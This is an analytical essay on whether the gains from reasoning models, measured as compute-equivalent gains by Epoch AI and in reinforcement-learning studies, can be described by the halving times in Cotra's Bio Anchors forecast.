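A halving time can express part of what reasoning methods gained. On maths and science tests, the first reasoning models did about as well as ordinary models probably would have with ten times the training computation, and Cotra's term for better algorithms can include a factor of ten. But perhaps half of that gain came from longer answers, and some tasks showed hardly any gain. In a few experiments, reinforcement learning also produced abilities that the original model had not shown in hundreds of attempts.

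### What a halving time takes for granted

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes software progress as a shift in the curve that relates training computation to capability. With better software, developers need less computation to reach any given level, so the curve moves to the left. A halving time says how fast it moves. This makes sense only under four conditions:

1. There is a fixed level of capability that both the old and the new methods can reach.
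2. The old methods need a finite multiple of the new methods' computation to reach it.
3. That multiple is roughly the same for different tasks and for training runs of different sizes.
4. The comparison counts the same costs for both.

The ImageNet study behind Cotra's halving times met most of these conditions, but Cotra had to assume that its result would carry over to other tasks and much larger training runs.

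Researchers compare reasoning methods with ordinary training on the same scale by using the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which developers would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement without the new method. In the simplest case, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a 2x gain means a model reaches the same error in predicting text with half the computation.

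For a benchmark, the calculation needs a curve $f$ that predicts a model's score from its training computation:

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{f^{-1}(s_{\text{new}})}{C_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{new}}$ is the score with the new method, $f^{-1}(s_{\text{new}})$ is the computation an ordinary model would need for that score, and $C_{\text{old}}$ is the computation used to train the original model. Suppose a company trains a model with 1e25 FLOP and it scores 50%. The company's other models suggest that 1e26 FLOP would raise the score to 70%. If reinforcement learning on reasoning takes the original model to 70%, the gain is 1e26 divided by 1e25, or 10x. If the reinforcement learning added 20% to the training computation, the net gain is about 8.3x.

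### A tenfold gain, partly from longer answers

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, applies this method to OpenAI's models. It treats o1 as GPT-4o with added reasoning training, and fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's ordinary models. On the hard science questions of GPQA Diamond, o1 at its highest setting gained about 9x over GPT-4o. Estimates from two sets of competition maths problems, and from a comparison of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also fell between 1x and 100x, with a central value of around 10x. Epoch AI thinks this gain is plausibly bigger than those from the transformer or mixture-of-experts networks, at least on these tests.

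For Cotra, a tenfold gain would have been many years' worth of progress:

| Gain | Halving time of 3.5 years | Halving time of 2 years | Improvement of 3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2x | 5.8 years | 3.3 years | 1 year |
| 10x | 11.6 years | 6.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 100x | 23.3 years | 13.3 years | 4.2 years |

It would also use up one of the two orders of magnitude that she allowed for all progress this century under the short-horizon hypothesis.

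However, only part of the tenfold gain comes from training, and the rest comes from thinking at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without this thinking, which let Epoch AI estimate that the two contributed roughly equally. If the contributions multiply, each is worth about 3.2x, and only the part from training belongs in Cotra's efficiency factor. Even that part may be too large, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor with the extra thinking turned off. Turning it on increased the output by another factor of 10 to 20.

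The comparison therefore breaks the rule that both sides must count the same kinds of computation. Participants in a discussion of *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* disagreed about whether this matters. One listed reasoning training among the reasons an estimate of algorithmic progress might be too high. Another replied that people would count the transformer as algorithmic progress, but conceded that the comparison might be improper if computation spent on answering replaces training computation. The concession seems right. Reasoning training is a new training method, as the transformer was a new architecture, but a forecaster who credits the whole tenfold gain to training leaves out the computation needed to produce much longer answers.

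The estimate is very uncertain. OpenAI hasn't said which ordinary model each reasoning model was built on, and o3 may have come from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. Epoch AI had too few data points to fit curves for the Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok models. It also ignored improvements in pre-training, which might make the estimate too low.

There may also not be enough text in the world for the hypothetical training run. A 1,000x gain over a frontier model would correspond to a pre-training run that nobody could carry out. This is less of a problem for Cotra's definition, because her imaginary project already has the data it needs.

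Forecasters can also easily count the gain from reasoning twice or not at all. Epoch AI's estimate that training requirements halve every eight months comes from models' accuracy in predicting the next word, which reasoning training doesn't aim to improve. A forecaster who uses that rate has to add the gain from reasoning separately. Estimates based on the falling price of reaching a given benchmark score, such as Gundlach and colleagues', probably include some of that gain already.

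### The gain varies with the task

Epoch AI also compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts across its collection of benchmarks. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks, but rose by more than five percentage points on most of the others. Reasoning models did little better at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. OpenAI reportedly found that o1-preview was hardly better than GPT-4o at personal writing and editing. Where scores did improve, the size of the gain varied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget gained four times as much on a mock version of the AIME as on GPQA Diamond.

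One likely reason is that a program can check a maths answer, which gives training a clear signal. But this doesn't explain every case. On AidanBench, which tests open-ended answers, several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, an ordinary model known for good writing, even though OpenAI had probably trained it with more computation. The 10% figure probably understates how much real work gains nothing, because most benchmark questions have definite answers.

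Uneven gains matter because a transformative model has to do many kinds of work. Suppose a new method cuts the computation needed to train some skills tenfold but doesn't help with others, and each group accounts for half of the model's training computation. The total falls to 55%, an overall gain of only 1.8x. Cotra lengthened her halving times partly for this reason, but she was thinking of steady progress, not of a method whose gains seem to depend on how easily a program can check the answers.

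The gain may also depend on the size of the model. Epoch AI distinguishes methods that help about equally at every scale from methods whose benefit depends on the amount of computation. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, is an example of the first kind. Reinforcement learning on reasoning seems to be of the second kind, since it did little for DeepSeek's smaller general models. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used the same training settings for models with 104 billion and one trillion parameters. The larger model reached 89% on the 2024 AIME after 3,600 steps, while the smaller one reached 72% after 5,200.

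This measures the gain only indirectly, because the larger model also started with more knowledge. But it is a reason to be wary of applying a factor of ten, measured on models from 2024 and 2025, to a brain-scale network. The factor could be much larger there, or it could be smaller if a network of that size could already do most of what reinforcement learning adds.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or draw them out?

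The hardest of the four conditions to test is whether the old methods can reach the same capability at all. Researchers have tried to test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem, both before reinforcement learning (the "base model") and after. If the base model sometimes finds the answer, training may only have made that answer more likely. If it never does, training may have added a new capability.

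Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this comparison on maths, programming and visual problems, with up to 1,024 attempts each. With one attempt, the trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. The results for a 7-billion-parameter model show how this happened over the course of training:

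| Reinforcement learning steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After reinforcement learning, a base model was much better at solving problems on the first try, but the range of problems it could solve was slightly narrower. On the 2024 AIME, it solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once before the training and 19 afterward, and those 19 were all among the original 23.

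A model with hundreds of attempts can sometimes guess a numerical answer correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. The base model had produced at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 of the 25 hardest school maths problems it solved, so guessing doesn't explain much of the result there. Guessing correctly is even less likely in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

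*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning fixed 29 problems that the model had got wrong when it gave its single most likely answer. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

An efficiency term suits this outcome, because the old and new methods reach the same answers and more pre-training would also raise the base model's chance of success on its first attempt. The compute-equivalent gain measures how much more pre-training the base model would need to match the new method. The number of attempts doesn't give that amount directly, because a model that needs one attempt instead of 64 saves computation when it answers, while Cotra's efficiency factor concerns the computation used to train it.

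### Experiments that found new abilities

Yue and colleagues studied models with at most 32 billion parameters and left open whether longer training could take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. Several later experiments suggest that it can.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language based on an old puzzle game, so that no model could have seen it during pre-training. In one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model solved nothing in 128 attempts per problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help, because every attempt got a score of zero. The researchers therefore gave partial credit at first for each test a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model still solved fewer than 1% of the problems, and then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

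This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than make familiar answers more likely. But the result depended on a carefully chosen sequence of rewards, and the same approach failed completely on a harder family of puzzles. In another test, using simulations of bouncing balls, the trained model could combine skills it had learned separately, but its score stayed near zero on problems that required a new kind of solution.

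Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, had even more control over what their model knew, because they trained a small transformer from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as replacing "dff" with "b". They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to a particular letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, the ordinary step-by-step solution was too long to fit. At the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, but after reinforcement learning the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts that combine several steps into one, although its pre-training data never showed such a shortcut as a single step.

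The base model failed partly because its answers were limited in length. With more tokens, it might have reached the same result one step at a time. This matters for a halving time because the shortcut, although a new procedure, may also be a way to reach an old result with less computation.

At a much larger scale, Tang and colleagues found both effects in the same training run. The share of problems that their trillion-parameter model could solve within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while the model's success on the first attempt kept improving. They call these stages "discovery" and "sharpening", though they argue that reinforcement learning can't supply mathematical ideas that were missing from pre-training.

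Two other studies help explain why the results vary. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked which problems a model could solve within 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but others stopped being solvable, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. An overall score can therefore stay flat while a model gains some abilities and loses others. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, the model solved more problems than its base model on difficult benchmarks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on a specially designed sequence of problems produced more consistent gains over 256 attempts than standard training did.

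The evidence from tool use is suggestive but more limited. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), Zhai, Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained model solved five that the base model had failed in 64 attempts, and failed one that the base model had solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a result at least this favourable would occur about 11% of the time. On simpler search questions, the trained model also gained five and lost one, and the two results together are harder to attribute to chance. It made no net gain in mathematics, but its training had included none.

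*KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did as well in one attempt as its base model did in eight, and better in two than the base model did in sixteen. The paper presents this as evidence of new abilities. But a simple gain in efficiency could also produce an advantage of about eightfold at both points, and sixteen attempts are too few to show what the base model can't do.

### What an apparently new ability does to the ratio

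If the old methods can never reach some capability, the ratio of the compute they would need to the compute the new methods need is infinite, and no halving time can describe the improvement. The experiments don't quite establish that the old methods have such a limit, for two reasons.

First, a model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3% per attempt. Language models also give almost any text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts a base model would write a correct solution by accident. The ratio might be finite but too large to have any practical meaning. A trillionfold improvement could be entered into Cotra's formula, but nobody would have predicted it from a steady rate.

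More importantly, these experiments keep the base model the same size. A halving time compares the new method with the old one at any scale, and Cotra's imaginary project can train a far larger model. A network with 1,000 times as much pre-training might solve the puzzles in *RL Grokking Recipe* without any reinforcement learning, but nobody has tried this. The experiments therefore show that the gain can be very large for a given model, but not that the older methods could never match it at a larger scale.

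Sun and colleagues' experiment makes a single multiplier look unreliable. The model made almost no visible progress for hundreds of steps, then learned to solve the whole family of puzzles. A forecaster would have measured almost no gain shortly before the jump and a gain too large to calculate shortly afterwards.

### Why the overall trends don't settle it

If individual experiments are too narrow, the progress of the best models might show how much reasoning methods contributed. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. But the index measures what models can do and doesn't separate the causes of improvement. The speedup began five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. Developers were also spending more on training and using better data, and reasoning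 models were using more computation to answer.

Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, this was because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Post-training is everything developers do after pre-training, including reinforcement learning.

The comparison shows that the total computation used in training had become a poor guide to which model was better, but not how much computation reasoning training saved. Post-training also includes work on style, safety and following instructions, and GPT-5 may have had better data or a better architecture. GPT-5 could also think before answering, while GPT-4.5 could not. According to the title of Epoch AI's article, GPT-6 "probably won't" repeat the pattern, so the drop may reflect where OpenAI chose to use its computation for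 one generation more than a lasting trend.

### Was the 2024 change too small to matter?

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander sees only two sharp bends in the history of AI. The first was in the size of training runs around 2010, and Cotra already knew about it. The second was in the length of tasks that models could complete, around 2024, when developers began to let models use much more computation to answer. He thinks the second bend probably wasn't a major cause of Cotra's late date, because it was in something she wasn't measuring and was probably too small to matter on her scale.

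Epoch AI's estimate largely supports him on size. A tenfold gain brings the date forward by about 2.6 years at the rates Cotra assumed for the years after 2025, and by about one year at the faster rates in Epoch AI's later data. Both figures halve if only the part of the gain from training counts.

He is only partly right about the parameter. Longer answers do fall outside Cotra's formula, but the new training method is algorithmic progress, which she included. Epoch AI roughly estimates that each accounts for about half of the gain.

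The best argument against treating the change as part of one smooth rate is that the average can mislead forecasts. Suppose that efficiency doubles every year for six years, and that a new method also brings a single tenfold jump. The total improvement is 640x, or an average of 2.9x a year. A forecaster who knows only the average will predict another 640x over the next six years, which will be ten times too high if efficiency keeps doubling every year but no second jump comes. A forecaster who leaves out the jump will predict too little improvement if another one does come.

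Reasoning methods may temporarily raise the rate of progress as well as produce a jump. Developers could increase reinforcement learning quickly because they started from a small amount, less than 4% of the pre-training computation for R1-Zero. Two tenfold increases from there would bring it to almost four times the original pre-training computation. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total budget, so gains that depend on its rapid growth should slow.

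Epoch AI's factor of ten comes from tests that ordinary models could already partly pass, but Cotra's requirement concerns a model that can learn unfamiliar jobs. Nobody knows whether pre-training alone would ever produce one. If it wouldn't, and reinforcement learning on long tasks would, then the new method took the requirement from impossible to feasible, even if it was worth only a factor of ten on science questions. Cotra called that kind of change a breakthrough and gave it no halving time.

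Alexander's judgement is therefore reasonable for the gains that people have measured, but extending it to transformative AI requires assuming that the older methods would also have produced transformative AI. A forecaster who doubts this could keep a steady rate for ordinary improvements and add a yearly chance of a jump. If each year has a one in six chance of a tenfold jump, there is about a one in three chance of no jump in six years. If efficiency otherwise doubles every year, it would improve 64x over those six years with no jump and at least 640x with one or more. A fixed rate of about 2.9x a year would give 640x in every case.
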